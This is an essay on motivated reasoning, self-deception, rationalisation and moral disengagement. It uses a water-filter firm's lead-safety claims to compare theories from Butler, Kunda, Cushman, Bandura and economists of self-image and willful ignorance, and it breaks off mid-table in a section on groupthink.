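# Motivated reasoning, self-serving moral justifications and the judging of institutions

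## What motivated justification is, and how it differs from lying

People engage in motivated reasoning when a wish to reach a particular conclusion influences their thinking, often without their noticing. Moral philosophers described the habit in the eighteenth century, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the middle of the twentieth. It matters in ethics and public life because people and organisations often give moral reasons for conduct that also benefits them, and others must judge how seriously to take those reasons.

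Suppose the managing director of a firm that makes household water filters says that selling them protects the public, because old pipes in the region leach lead into the tap water. She is giving a moral reason for something that also makes the firm money. This is a self-serving justification, a reason that a person or organisation offers for conduct that benefits them. Such a reason can still be good, since the pipes may well leach lead and the filters may well remove it. The speaker in this example is one person because it is harder to say what it would mean for the firm itself to believe something.

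### Three readings of one statement

The director's justification is impartial if she believes it and would still believe it if it did not benefit her. In that case, she would have drawn the same conclusion from the same lead tests if she had worked for the water company, which benefits when people trust tap water. Her justification is sincere but motivated if she believes it now but would have found those tests reassuring if she had worked for the water company. It is insincere if she thinks the water is safe and talks about lead because worried people buy filters.

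Two questions separate these readings.

| Reading | Does the speaker believe it? | Would the speaker still believe it if the interest ran the other way? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere but motivated | Yes | No |
| Insincere | No | Does not arise |

Some people don't fit clearly into any one row. Suppose someone would believe in the filters if they had no stake, but would stop believing in them if they worked for the water company. That person is neither clearly impartial nor clearly motivated.

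Only the insincere director is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, on which a liar tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A director who has talked herself into worrying about lead does not believe her statement is false, however convenient the worry is. A person can also be insincere without lying by saying something true in order to mislead, which philosophers call paltering. In the entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. The director would be paltering if she said, truthfully, "our filters remove lead" while knowing that the local water contains none, because she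 would want the public to infer a justification she did not believe.

Sometimes there is also no definite answer to whether someone believes something. Philosophers used to model self-deception on one person deceiving another, so that the self-deceiver knows the truth and sets out to believe the opposite. This is hard to make sense of, because a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two alternatives. Some philosophers argue that self-deception need not be intentional. A mother who badly wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may misread the school reports just because of that wish, without ever having believed that her daughter has difficulties. Others argue that the self-deceiver is in a state somewhere between believing and not believing. If the second group is right, some directors belong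 between "sincere but motivated" and "insincere", and no amount of evidence would place them fully in either category. Most accounts also hold that self-deception involves a false belief, whereas a sincere but motivated justification may be true.

Whether the filters protect anyone depends on whether the pipes put lead in the water, and neither of the two questions settles that. An impartial director may have relied on a faulty laboratory, and a lying director may be right by accident. The entry on lying gives an example of the second case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the cemetery turns out to be where he is hiding.

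### Rationalisation and hypocrisy

To rationalise is to find reasons for an act after choosing it on other grounds. The filter firm might have entered the business because the margins were good, and only begun to talk about lead a year later. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes a person who acts, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then often adopts them. He cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more, though this preference could not have guided their choice because they had not made one. Cushman thinks this habit is useful on the whole.

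Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, use a narrower definition. A person rationalises when some factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, both makes them favour a conclusion and biases their search for reasons to support it. This excludes deliberate lies, because a rationaliser has to accept the reasons at least weakly and for a while. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't sell papers, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody does the same. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger keep the money.

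Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for such cases. If Dana's reasons had not been available, she would have kept her conclusion and looked for other reasons, or given up looking. If she had not wanted the money, she would not have found those reasons good enough. The second test is close to asking what the filter director would believe at the water company. But they treat the tests as diagnostic, not as a definition, because both can give the wrong result. A person with a strong wish sometimes gives it up for lack of any plausible reason, and a habitual rationaliser sometimes hits on reasons that would have satisfied a careful and disinterested inquirer. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, had already argued that a person can be rationalising even when the argument is sound.

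Hypocrisy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes a tradition in which hypocrites pretend to hold principles in order to mislead others from one in which they make exceptions for themselves. The insincere director is a hypocrite in the first sense. A director who condemns a rival for frightening customers and then frightens customers herself is a hypocrite in the second, and she may be sincere.

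The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, in *Moral masquerades*, uses "moral hypocrisy" for the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. He holds that fully satisfying this motive requires self-deception. *Hypocrisy and self-deception* (1997), a paper in *Philosophical Psychology*, argues that pretence might become belief because consciously deceiving everyone around you is self-defeating. Selfish hypocrites would do better to believe their own story, so real hypocrites should be hard to find. This argument about what would serve hypocrites best gives some reason to hesitate before calling the director a liar, but it doesn't show how many people in her position are lying.

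### Butler, Smith and Kunda

Joseph Butler's 1726 sermon *Upon Self-Deceit* starts from the biblical story of King David, who took another man's wife and had the man killed. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who seized a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David angrily condemns the rich man to death and fails to see that the story is about him. Butler's explanation is that people who look only at their own side of a matter really do not know what there is to say on the other. When they deliberate, they look for reasons to justify an action or "palliate it, not to others, but to themselves", whereas a liar wants to convince someone else.

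Butler also thought that self-deceit works best where duties have no exact limits. Anyone can define theft, but nobody can say exactly when hard dealing becomes oppression, so people can draw the line where it suits them. "Protecting the public" is similarly inexact. He suspected that self-deceivers always have some inkling of where the trouble lies, and compared them to spendthrifts who never look into their accounts because they already know, in a general way, that the accounts are bad. Researchers now study a related behavior called willful ignorance, which is avoiding easily available information about how one's choice affects others. The director would be guilty of it if she never paid for a cheap test of the local water because it might show that the water was clean and her customers were wasting their money.

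Adam Smith argued in *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people judge their own conduct by trying to see it as an impartial spectator would, an imagined bystander with no stake in the matter. They fail before acting because passion distorts their view. They fail again afterwards, when the passion has cooled, because it is "so disagreeable to think ill of ourselves" that they look away from the damaging facts. Psychologists would now say that they are protecting their self-image, their belief about how moral they are. *Self-Serving Justifications*, a theoretical paper on misconduct by people who value their morality highly, also separates what people do before a violation from what they do after it. Beforehand they redefine a doubtful act as excusable, and afterwards they do things that seem to compensate for it.

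Smith's remedy was general rules. People form them by watching how others behave and noticing what shocks them, and the rules still restrain them when their judgement fails. An enraged man might think his enemy's death small compensation for a slight, but he has long since resolved never to take that kind of revenge.

The modern account of the mechanism comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review of the experiments up to that date. She distinguished the goal of being accurate from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memories for beliefs and rules that support the answer they want, and sometimes combine them into new beliefs. For example, a student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and works out a theory of why someone with her personality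 should succeed. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", so the student draws her conclusion only if she can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. She does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

Because of this limit, the filter director would struggle to believe her own statement if every test in the region had found no lead, whereas mixed results would give her some evidence to cite. The limit also means that her reasons will look much like an impartial person's, since she put them together to withstand the same scrutiny. A closer reading of the statement will often not reveal whether she reasoned impartially or from a motive to reach that conclusion.

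Kunda was answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that people might reach flattering conclusions without any wish to, simply because those conclusions seemed likely given what they already believed. A director who has spent ten years reading about lead poisoning, for example, could overrate the danger even if her salary had no influence on her judgment. Kunda's best reply came from experiments in which people freely argued against their own views and then shifted those views to match. The shift did not happen when researchers gave them a tranquilliser that reduced their physical arousal, which is hard to explain if people were only drawing inferences from their existing beliefs. This is good evidence that motives play some part, but Kunda was more guarded about her specific claim that they bias memory search, calling the case "by no means ironclad".

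More recent work has questioned the idea that people always think they are objective. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 122 adults in one study and 225 in another about beliefs such as whether God exists or whether people have free will. The moral value that participants saw in a belief predicted how firmly they held it, even after accounting for the evidence they thought they had. In later studies, people whose moral concerns had biased their reasoning often recognised this and approved of it. So the director might readily admit that she errs on the side of alarm where children and lead are concerned. But these participants admitted to a moral bias, and a person can do that without noticing that they also have a financial one.

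### The observer's own reasoning

Cynicism is the belief that self-interest is the main motive behind what people or organisations do, including their good acts. A cynic who hears the director will immediately assume that her justification is motivated or a lie, and may be right. Some suspicion is reasonable. If the firm paid a chemist to report on the safety of the water, the chemist would have a conflict of interest, because they would owe others an impartial judgement but gain from a particular verdict. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a similar case, in which an ice-cream makers' lobby produces a study showing that ice cream lengthens life. Readers who look for the flaw in the study are not rationalising, because they have good grounds to expect one.

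But an observer who explains other people's reasons by their interests may also be reasoning badly. Kunda describes an experiment in which people read about a woman's behaviour and, days later, judged whether she would suit a particular job. They recalled more of her outgoing behaviour if the job needed an extravert, and more of her introverted behaviour if it needed an introvert. Someone who asks "is this firm only in it for the money?" is likely to search for evidence in the same one-sided way. The observer may also have a stake in the answer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that assuming too quickly that others are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, an excuse for dismissing what they say.

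The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, adds that whom we consider biased about a topic depends partly on our own view of it. Someone who is sure that the tap water is safe will more readily find the director biased than someone who is worried about it. That need not be a mistake, since a belief that contradicts good evidence does call for an explanation. But it would be circular for the same person to then treat the director's supposed bias as further reason to think the water is safe, because the charge of bias rested on that view.

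Butler also saw a practical harm. "Slight observers", he wrote, notice that a man is honest in some matters and partial in others, and conclude that his whole character is false. The man knows this is untrue, so he assumes that no part of the accusation is true.

So an observer needs some justification for preferring one reading of the director's statement to another, whether or not the observer puts numbers on the readings. Good intentions are not enough. In research that Kunda reviews, telling people to be objective did not stop them judging unwelcome studies more harshly, but asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result did.

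Theory can explain why people might come to believe what suits them and what signs this would leave. In experiments, researchers can vary what a person stands to gain, hold the rest of the situation fixed and see whether the person's stated belief changes. Field data can show whether the same pattern appears where real money and careers are at stake, though its cause is less certain. Organisational records can show what people inside a firm knew and wrote to one another while the firm was telling the public something else.

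## Theories of why people believe justifications that suit them

Kunda's account explains how motivated reasoning works, but not what people gain from it. False beliefs are usually harmful, and the filter director would make better decisions about her own family's drinking water if she knew the true state of the pipes. Theorists have suggested several possible benefits of a convenient belief. It might let her think well of herself, help her win over customers, or allow her to do things that her conscience would otherwise prevent. Another possibility is that people often learn something true by inventing reasons for what they have done.

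### Protecting a self-image

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole assume that people do not know their own characters very well. Someone who wonders how generous she is has to judge partly by what she remembers doing, much as she would judge a neighbour. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review the research that has grown out of this idea. If people learn about themselves from their own actions, they have a reason to act in ways that will reassure them later, which economists call self-signalling. They also have a reason to avoid choices that might reveal something unwelcome about them.

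A good self-image is pleasant in itself, but it is worth more to people who have already invested in it. A director who has spent twenty years on what she regards as public health work has more to lose by doubting its value than a new recruit. The more she believes in the work, the more of her life she puts into it, which gives her still more reason to believe. Bénabou and Henkel call this pattern escalating commitment and note that it can leave people worse off.

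Grossman and van der Weele used self-signalling to explain willful ignorance in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), later published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). They wanted to explain why ignorance would protect a person's self-image when she knows that she chose it, since it should then be a poor excuse, at least in her own eyes.

In their model, a person decides whether to pay for an action that may or may not help others. Before deciding, she can find out whether it would help. Her utility, meaning how well off she is by her own lights, is:

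u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | σ, a]

This is what she gets from helping, minus what she gives up to find out, plus the value of her self-image. The variable *a* is 1 if she helps and 0 if she does not. *W* is the good that helping does, which is either a fixed amount or nothing, and *c* is what she gives up to help. The weight θ is how much she cares about other people, so θW − c is the good she does, weighted by how much she cares, minus what she gives up to do it. *I* is 1 if she finds out and 0 if she does not, and *k* is what she gives up to find out. E[θ | σ, a] is how caring an observer would expect her to be after seeing what she knew (σ) and what she did (*a*), and μ is how much that expectation matters to her.

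The observer here is part of the person being observed. Grossman and van der Weele compare it to Adam Smith's imagined spectator. It could also be the person's future self, who will remember what she knew and did but not her motives.

The model's population includes some people who care only about money and others who care about the welfare of strangers to varying degrees. Grossman and van der Weele show that there can be an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody would do better by choosing differently, where the more caring people find out whether help is needed and give it if so, while the less caring ones stay ignorant and keep their money. Anyone who learned that help was needed and still refused would look like a person who cares only about money, because only such people do that. Those who stay ignorant are a more mixed group, since some of them would have helped if they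 had known. Staying ignorant therefore damages a person's self-image, but less than knowingly refusing would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that option A pays a person $6, option B pays her $5, and there is a one-half chance that A harms someone else. Choosing A would hurt her self-image by an amount she values at $1.50 if she knew that it did harm, but at $0.30 if she didn't know whether it did. She would therefore choose B if she knew about the harm and A if she didn't know.

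| Her situation | What she chooses | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| She has to know, and A does harm | B | $5.00, because A would be worth only 6 − 1.50 = $4.50 |
| She chooses to find out | B if A does harm, A if it does not | ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = $5.50 on average |
| She stays ignorant | A | 6 − 0.30 = $5.70 |

In the example, a woman would give up a dollar to avoid knowingly harming someone, yet she turns down free information about whether she is harming them, and would even pay up to 20 cents to avoid finding out. If she cared only about how much each person ends up with, she would want to know whether there was any harm to prevent. The example is simpler than the model, in which people also care about others directly and self-image alone is never enough to make them help.

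If challenged, she could correctly say that she would have chosen B had she known. This justification is sincere, and her interests explain why she can give it. As long as the filter director never orders the test, she can likewise say sincerely that she would stop selling filters in any town with clean pipes.

The self-image account makes some predictions that its rivals do not. People should avoid awkward information even in complete privacy, because they worry about how they see themselves. They should also lose interest in staying ignorant once they have committed themselves. Suppose the person in the example must say what she would do in each case before deciding whether to find out which case she is in. Ignorance can no longer get her the extra dollar, so she may as well satisfy her curiosity. She should also be more willing to find out when behaving well costs her little. If B paid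 $5.80, finding out would be worth $5.90 on average, which is more than the $5.70 she gets from ignorance. Researchers have tested such predictions in laboratory games with payoffs like these. Grossman and Hua's (2025) review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reports that people do avoid information less when fairness costs them less.

But the model is better at explaining why the director never tests the water than why she becomes convinced that the water is bad. Bénabou and Henkel point out that people who fully understand their own habit of dodging bad news will correct for it. Their opinions of themselves will be less precise than they could have been, but not too high on average. To end up with an inflated opinion of herself, a person has to overlook that she avoided finding out. Bénabou and Henkel think there is good evidence that many people do overlook this, at least in part,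 but that is a finding about human weakness and does not follow from the equation.

### Persuading other people

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that humans evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive one another. Someone who knows she is lying may show signs of it, and she has to keep the truth in mind while telling a different story, which takes mental effort. If others catch her, they are likely to punish her more severely than they would for an honest mistake. A person who believes her own story avoids these problems. She can also show more confidence than the facts warrant, which von Hippel and Trivers think brings many social advantages.

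The theory has to explain how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that mental processes can operate separately, so that someone's conscious memories and attitudes differ from her unconscious ones. The director might then sincerely tell a customer that the water is dangerous while keeping an unconscious memory of the reassuring test results. This would explain why Butler thought self-deceivers half know the truth.

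On this account, people would deceive themselves most when they have someone to persuade. The director would worry more about lead as she prepares for a sales meeting, particularly if she expects the buyers to be good at spotting lies, and less when she has nobody to convince. The self-image account implies no such difference. Experimenters can compare the two accounts by giving some people a reason to persuade others and seeing whether their private beliefs change.

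Critics have questioned whether the function of self-deception is to persuade others. Egan (2011) argues in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself* that self-deception has considerable benefits of its own, so it could have evolved without helping people fool others. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. He also thinks the term "self-deception" is misleading, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part.

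In *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen describes how theorists arrive at evolutionary explanations of this kind. They observe that self-deception is widespread, take this as a sign that natural selection favoured it, and then look for a way it could have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Trivers proposed a plausible one. But a trait can also be widespread because it is a by-product of useful traits, which biologists call a spandrel. A mind that searches memory selectively to save effort might end up with flattering beliefs even if those beliefs never helped anyone persuade others.

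### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people come to do terrible things. In his theory, people adopt moral standards as they grow up and hold themselves to those standards because they expect to feel self-contempt if they behave badly. This expectation restrains them only when something activates it. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways people keep their standards but stop applying them to what they are doing.

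| Mechanism | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Sees the harm as serving a worthy purpose | A soldier thinks of killing as a way of preserving world peace |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm an innocent name | People in the nuclear industry call an explosion an "energetic disassembly" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | A politician's supporters excuse his lawbreaking by citing what his rivals did in office |
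| Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the one who really acted | A prison commandant says that he was carrying out orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Treats his own share as too small to count | A guard who straps prisoners' legs to the execution chair says, "I wasn't the executioner" |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | The crew of a bomber never think about the people below |
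| Dehumanisation | Regards the victims as less than human | Torturers in Greece call their victims "worms" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | One side in a feud picks out something the other side did and calls it the start |

These mechanisms often work together. Bandura describes Terpil, an American arms dealer who supplied despots with weapons and assassination equipment. Terpil called his company Intercontinental Technology and spoke of fulfilling "consumer needs". Ethics Unwrapped's *moral disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives a milder example from everyday commerce, in which a manufacturer reflects that his product kills people, but fewer than cigarettes do.

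Bandura thinks that moral justification, euphemism and favourable comparison are the most powerful mechanisms of moral disengagement when people combine them, because they can turn self-criticism into self-approval. Someone who believes that a harmful act serves a high purpose can know exactly what harm he is doing and still take pride in doing it well. In the self-image model, by contrast, a person who cares about her self-image cannot knowingly do harm without thinking worse of herself.

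The change is usually gradual. People begin with something mild that causes them only a little discomfort. As they repeat it, the discomfort fades and they can go a little further. The guard in the table helped at 126 executions. At first he would think about it after he got home, but in the end, he said, "it was just another job". If the filter director's marketing followed the same course, she might start with a leaflet that slightly overstated the risk and, some years later, approve one that would have shocked her at the beginning. She could defend the later leaflet sincerely, so an observer could learn little from her sincerity about how she came to approve it.

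Bandura's theory predicts that changes in wording, distance from the victim or the sharing of responsibility can lead people to do more harm, even if their moral standards and what they stand to gain stay the same. He and his colleagues tested this in 1975 by asking people to supervise a group of problem-solvers and punish poor performance with electric shocks. The shocks never reached anyone, but the supervisors did not know that. They chose stronger shocks when they decided as a group than when each was personally responsible, and when the researchers had described the problem-solvers in degrading terms. The shocks were strongest when both conditions applied. Supervisors who were personally responsible for people described in humane terms rarely offered excuses.

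This supports the claim that circumstances can weaken self-restraint. The table still can't be used as a test for motivated reasoning, because each of the eight excuses is sometimes a good reason. Some soldiers really are fighting ruthless oppressors, and some junior employees really had no say. Bandura begins with conduct he already considers inhumane and then explains how people managed to live with it. An observer who doesn't yet know whether the filters are useful can't find out by noticing that the director has given a "moral justification" for selling them.

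Bandura writes that people do not usually do harm until they have justified it to themselves, whereas Cushman's theory is about justifications that come after the act.

### Rationalisation as useful inference

Cushman asks why people not only make up reasons for what they have done but also come to believe them. The best-known answer is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant when their beliefs do not fit their actions and change the beliefs to relieve the feeling. Cushman accepts that this happens but considers the explanation incomplete. He compares it to saying that people eat because they are hungry, which is true but does not explain why hunger evolved.

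His own answer starts from the fact that much behaviour does not come from reasoning. Instinct, habit and social norms also guide people, often well, because natural selection, experience or cultural evolution has shaped them. But they prompt actions without supplying the reasons for them. Suppose a woman who does not know that snakes can be venomous instinctively jumps back from one. She then asks herself, in effect, what she would have to believe for the jump to have been sensible, and comes to believe that snakes are dangerous. That belief played no part in making her jump, so it does not explain why she jumped. But it is true of many snakes, and she can now use it to plan a walk or warn a child.

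People can learn from norms in the same way. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic and especially risky for babies. The women avoid them because it is the custom, without knowing the risks in any detail. A mother who came up with a reason for her own behaviour might conclude that the seafood was dangerous. She would then also know not to feed it to her baby or to anyone who was ill, which she could not have learned from the custom alone.

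An obvious worry is that the woman could have invented any number of reasons. She might have decided that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman's reply is that sensible rationalising follows roughly the same rule as other inferences from evidence, known as Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The left side is how probable a belief is given what she did. It is proportional to how likely she would be to act that way if she held the belief, multiplied by how plausible the belief was to begin with. Biting and shooting crossbows would both explain why she jumped. But she already knows that animals cannot use crossbows, which rules out the crossbow explanation.

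A more serious objection, which Cushman raises himself, is that rationalising should spread mistakes from behaviour to beliefs. Someone who wants a biscuit and knows that the biscuits are in the kitchen might absent-mindedly walk into the living room. If he rationalised this, he would decide either that he had not wanted a biscuit or that the biscuits were in the living room. Cushman agrees that rationalising would be harmful if every action came from either sound reasoning or error, because people would then only rationalise their errors. He replies that many actions come from instinct, habit and norms instead, and that these actions contain information which reasoning lacks. People will sometimes rationalise a blunder, but he thinks they gain on average.

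Habits are a harder case for him, because the experience that formed the habit should already have taught the person whatever there was to learn. He answers that people often forget the details of that experience but keep the habit, or never noticed the details. A habit can also suggest a useful goal. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may work out that she is trying to catch her opponent off balance, and can then plan to do that.

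Cushman's reply to the main objection is reasonable within limits, but it does little to help the filter director. How much a person can learn by rationalising depends on what produced the action. If her firm began selling filters because the margins were good, its decision gives her evidence about profits but none about lead. She would repeat the mistake of the man in the living room if she inferred from the decision that the water must be dangerous. Cushman also measures success by biological fitness. Instincts that favour oneself and one's relatives may have served fitness very well, and the desires a person extracts from them could be useful to her without being fair to others.

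Cushman's theory predicts that people will change their beliefs to fit their actions even when they have no guilt to relieve and nobody to impress. The experiment on imaginary choices between holidays in Thailand and Greece fits this prediction, since the choice had no bearing on anyone's moral standing. So do experiments in which people choose between two items they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they say they value the chosen item more, and they are more likely to pick it again, so the change affects their behaviour as well as what they say. These results also fit dissonance theory. Cushman presents his account as an explanation of why dissonance exists, and does not claim that these experiments support one theory over the other.

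Cushman adds that people treat one another's behaviour in the same way, tending to see deliberate plans behind actions that came from habit or custom. He thinks this too can be useful, because a Fijian mother could learn about the fish by wondering why her neighbours avoid it. But it can also mislead observers, who may credit the director with a calculated motive, whether greedy or noble, when she is only doing what people in her trade have always done.

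### The limits of theory

These theories are compatible. Cushman thinks persuasion probably explains part of why people rationalise, and Bénabou and Henkel count persuading others among the reasons for wanting a good self-image. The director could have drifted into her belief by small steps, as Bandura describes, and kept it because it helps her to sell. A single case will rarely show which theory is right, so it is more useful to compare the theories where their predictions differ, such as on whether people still deceive themselves when they have no audience.

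A theory also can't show how common self-serving beliefs are. The self-signalling model proves that a person with certain preferences would be rational to choose not to know, but not that many people have those preferences. In the example above, if choosing A in ignorance had lowered her self-image by the equivalent of $0.60 instead of $0.30, ignorance would have been worth $5.40 and she would have preferred to find out. The theory can't establish which figure is realistic. Grossman and van der Weele also found that their model allows a second equilibrium, in which people consider chosen ignorance even more shameful than knowingly causing harm. In that equilibrium, nobody who cares about their self-image chooses ignorance, provided that information is easy to get. They say that only evidence can show which equilibrium people are in.

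People may also avoid information for reasons unrelated to morality. Grossman and Hua note that inattention and limited memory may account for a sizable share of what looks like willful ignorance, and that both are hard to represent in standard economic models. When Exley and Kessler (2023) ran experiments to separate these causes, they attributed only about 19% to 34% of the avoidance to concerns about image. A director who never ordered a water test may have feared the result, or she may not have thought to order one.

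## How organisations come to adopt flattering accounts of their own conduct

Several people besides the filter director shape what her firm tells the public. A chemist chooses which taps to sample, a marketing team writes the leaflets and a board approves the budget. Any of these people might come to believe something convenient in the ways that Bandura, Cushman and the others describe. But it is less clear what it would mean for the firm itself to have a motive, or how it could adopt a flattering account of its conduct that nobody in it set out to invent.

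### Whether an organisation can have a motive

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that group agents really exist, over and above the people who compose them, and that this is not mysterious. The doctrinal paradox, a puzzle about voting, helps to show what they mean. Suppose three board members must decide whether the firm can say that its filters protect the public. They agree that the claim is true only if the water contains dangerous amounts of lead and the filters remove it.

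| Board member | Is there dangerous lead? | Do the filters remove it? | Do the filters protect the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on whether the filters protect the public, the answer is no. If it votes on the other two questions and draws the conclusion from those results, the answer is yes, although two of the three members disagree. The firm's position therefore depends on its procedures as well as on its members' opinions. A board that chose whichever procedure gave the more profitable answer could reach self-serving conclusions even if every member voted honestly.

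Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Leo Townsend doubts that Pettit can make group agents unmysterious without making them redundant, a mere way of talking about their members. But an observer can judge the filter firm without settling that dispute if she distinguishes the members' motives, the firm's official reasons and the pressures that determine which policies survive. The members may be motivated by pay, curiosity or a real concern for children's health, while the firm prints its official reasons in its leaflets. If alarming leaflets sell more filters than calm ones, the firm will reprint the alarming ones, even if nobody there wanted to alarm anyone.

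People who talk about "the firm's motive" may mean any of these. It is hard to say whether a firm believes its official reasons, but it makes sense to ask whether it would still give them if its interests were the opposite. For example, would the same board, with the same test results, have approved the same leaflet if the firm earned its money from people trusting tap water?

### Unclear standards

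Organisations often leave it unclear what counts as good performance or acceptable risk, so their members can interpret these standards in their own favour. In *The Unwitting Accomplice*, Noval and Hernandez (2017) studied this by asking 395 business students to imagine that they and a Mr Bolen managed two branches of the same company. In the scenario, the company's president asked each student to recommend how to split a €100,000 bonus with Bolen. Some students read that the two branches had identical results. Others read that their own branch had a larger market share (9.4% against 6.6%) but a lower net income (€4.33 million against €5.33 million), and the rest read the reverse. In earlier research, people with nothing at stake had judged these two records equally good.

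| What the student read | Average agreement that "my performance was superior" (1 to 7) | Average share of the bonus the student kept |
|---|---|---|
| Identical results | 1.77 | 49.5% |
| Own branch better on market share | 4.33 | 52.8% |
| Own branch better on net income | 4.31 | 52.9% |

The students with mixed results took about €3,400 more than those with identical results. This is a small difference, and their average agreement was barely past the midpoint of the scale. The comparison is also a little unfair, because students with identical results had no basis for a claim.

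A second experiment gives clearer evidence of motivated reasoning. Noval and Hernandez gave 228 students a real test with a maths section and a verbal section. Two weeks later, they told each student that they had done exactly as well overall as a partner. In two of the three groups, they also told students which of the pair had done better at each section. The students then said which section was harder and divided 14 entries in a €100 lottery between themselves and their partners. Of those told they had done better at maths, 61% said maths was harder and 8% said the verbal section was. Of those told they had done better at the verbal section, 45% said it was harder and 26% said maths was. Students who rated their own stronger section as the harder one tended to keep more entries.

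The effect was stronger among students who approved of some groups dominating others and weaker among those who saw being moral as central to who they were. How much students cared about showing their morality to others, though, made no difference in the second experiment.

The experiments involved students dividing a prize, not a real organisation, but they suggest that an organisation can encourage self-serving beliefs just by leaving its standards vague. This fits Butler's remark that self-deceit works best where duties have no exact limits. If the filter firm has never decided how much lead makes water unsafe, each employee can choose a threshold that suits the sales figures.

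### Sliding by small steps

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents a theory of "moral seduction" in auditing. Auditors are accountants who check a company's financial reports on behalf of investors and the public. They have a conflict of interest because the company they check pays them and can replace them.

Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor might slide into fraud over four years. In the first year, she lets the client use an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond what is permitted, and she overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will correct the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are covering up what they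 have done.

Bandura also thought that people come to do harm gradually, but he emphasised that their discomfort fades with repetition. For the auditor, each approval also creates a new reason to give the next one. Admitting the mistake would certainly lose her income and standing, while keeping quiet might lead to a worse penalty or none at all, and people often prefer a gamble to a certain loss. Her job also makes it easier to go along with the client, because she only has to approve or reject figures that the client has prepared. In experiments, people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

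The auditor is probably sincere in the first year, but she cannot be in the fourth. A justification can therefore start out sincere but motivated and become insincere without any change in its wording.

Moore and colleagues think that most compromised professionals never notice the pressure on them. They base this mainly on psychological experiments, including some with professional auditors, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether lucrative consulting contracts have biased real audits. They also criticise US regulators who, at hearings in 2000, looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, because an auditor with an unconscious bias would never write one. This criticism is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an honest auditor would not write such a memo either.

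### When denial spreads between colleagues

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou asks when colleagues will encourage one another to ignore bad news. In his model, everyone in a group sees the same warning and decides whether to face or deny it. Denial feels better for a while because people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, but it also leads them to carry on with a project they ought to drop.

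Suppose two managers at the filter firm are developing a new product and receive discouraging test results. Carrying on takes 2 units of effort from a manager. If the product were good, each manager who carried on would earn each of them 5 units. While they wait for the outcome, each feels hope or dread worth 0.6 of whatever she expects. A manager who denies the bad news thinks they will both carry on and succeed, so she expects to earn 10 units and her hope is worth 6. These numbers are invented, and in this example people in denial entirely forget that they dismissed a warning.

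The table shows one manager's payoff, depending on what she and her colleague do. In the "ruinous" case, the product is so bad that each manager who carries on lowers both managers' payoffs by 5 units, perhaps because customers will sue. In the "disappointing" case, each manager who carries on still raises both payoffs by 1 unit.

| The truth about the product | What she does | If her colleague faces the news | If her colleague denies it |
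|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous | Faces it | 0 | −5 − 3 = −8 |
| Ruinous | Denies it | −2 + 6 − 5 = −1 | −2 + 6 − 10 = −6 |
| Disappointing | Faces it | 0 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Disappointing | Denies it | −2 + 6 + 1 = 5 | −2 + 6 + 2 = 6 |

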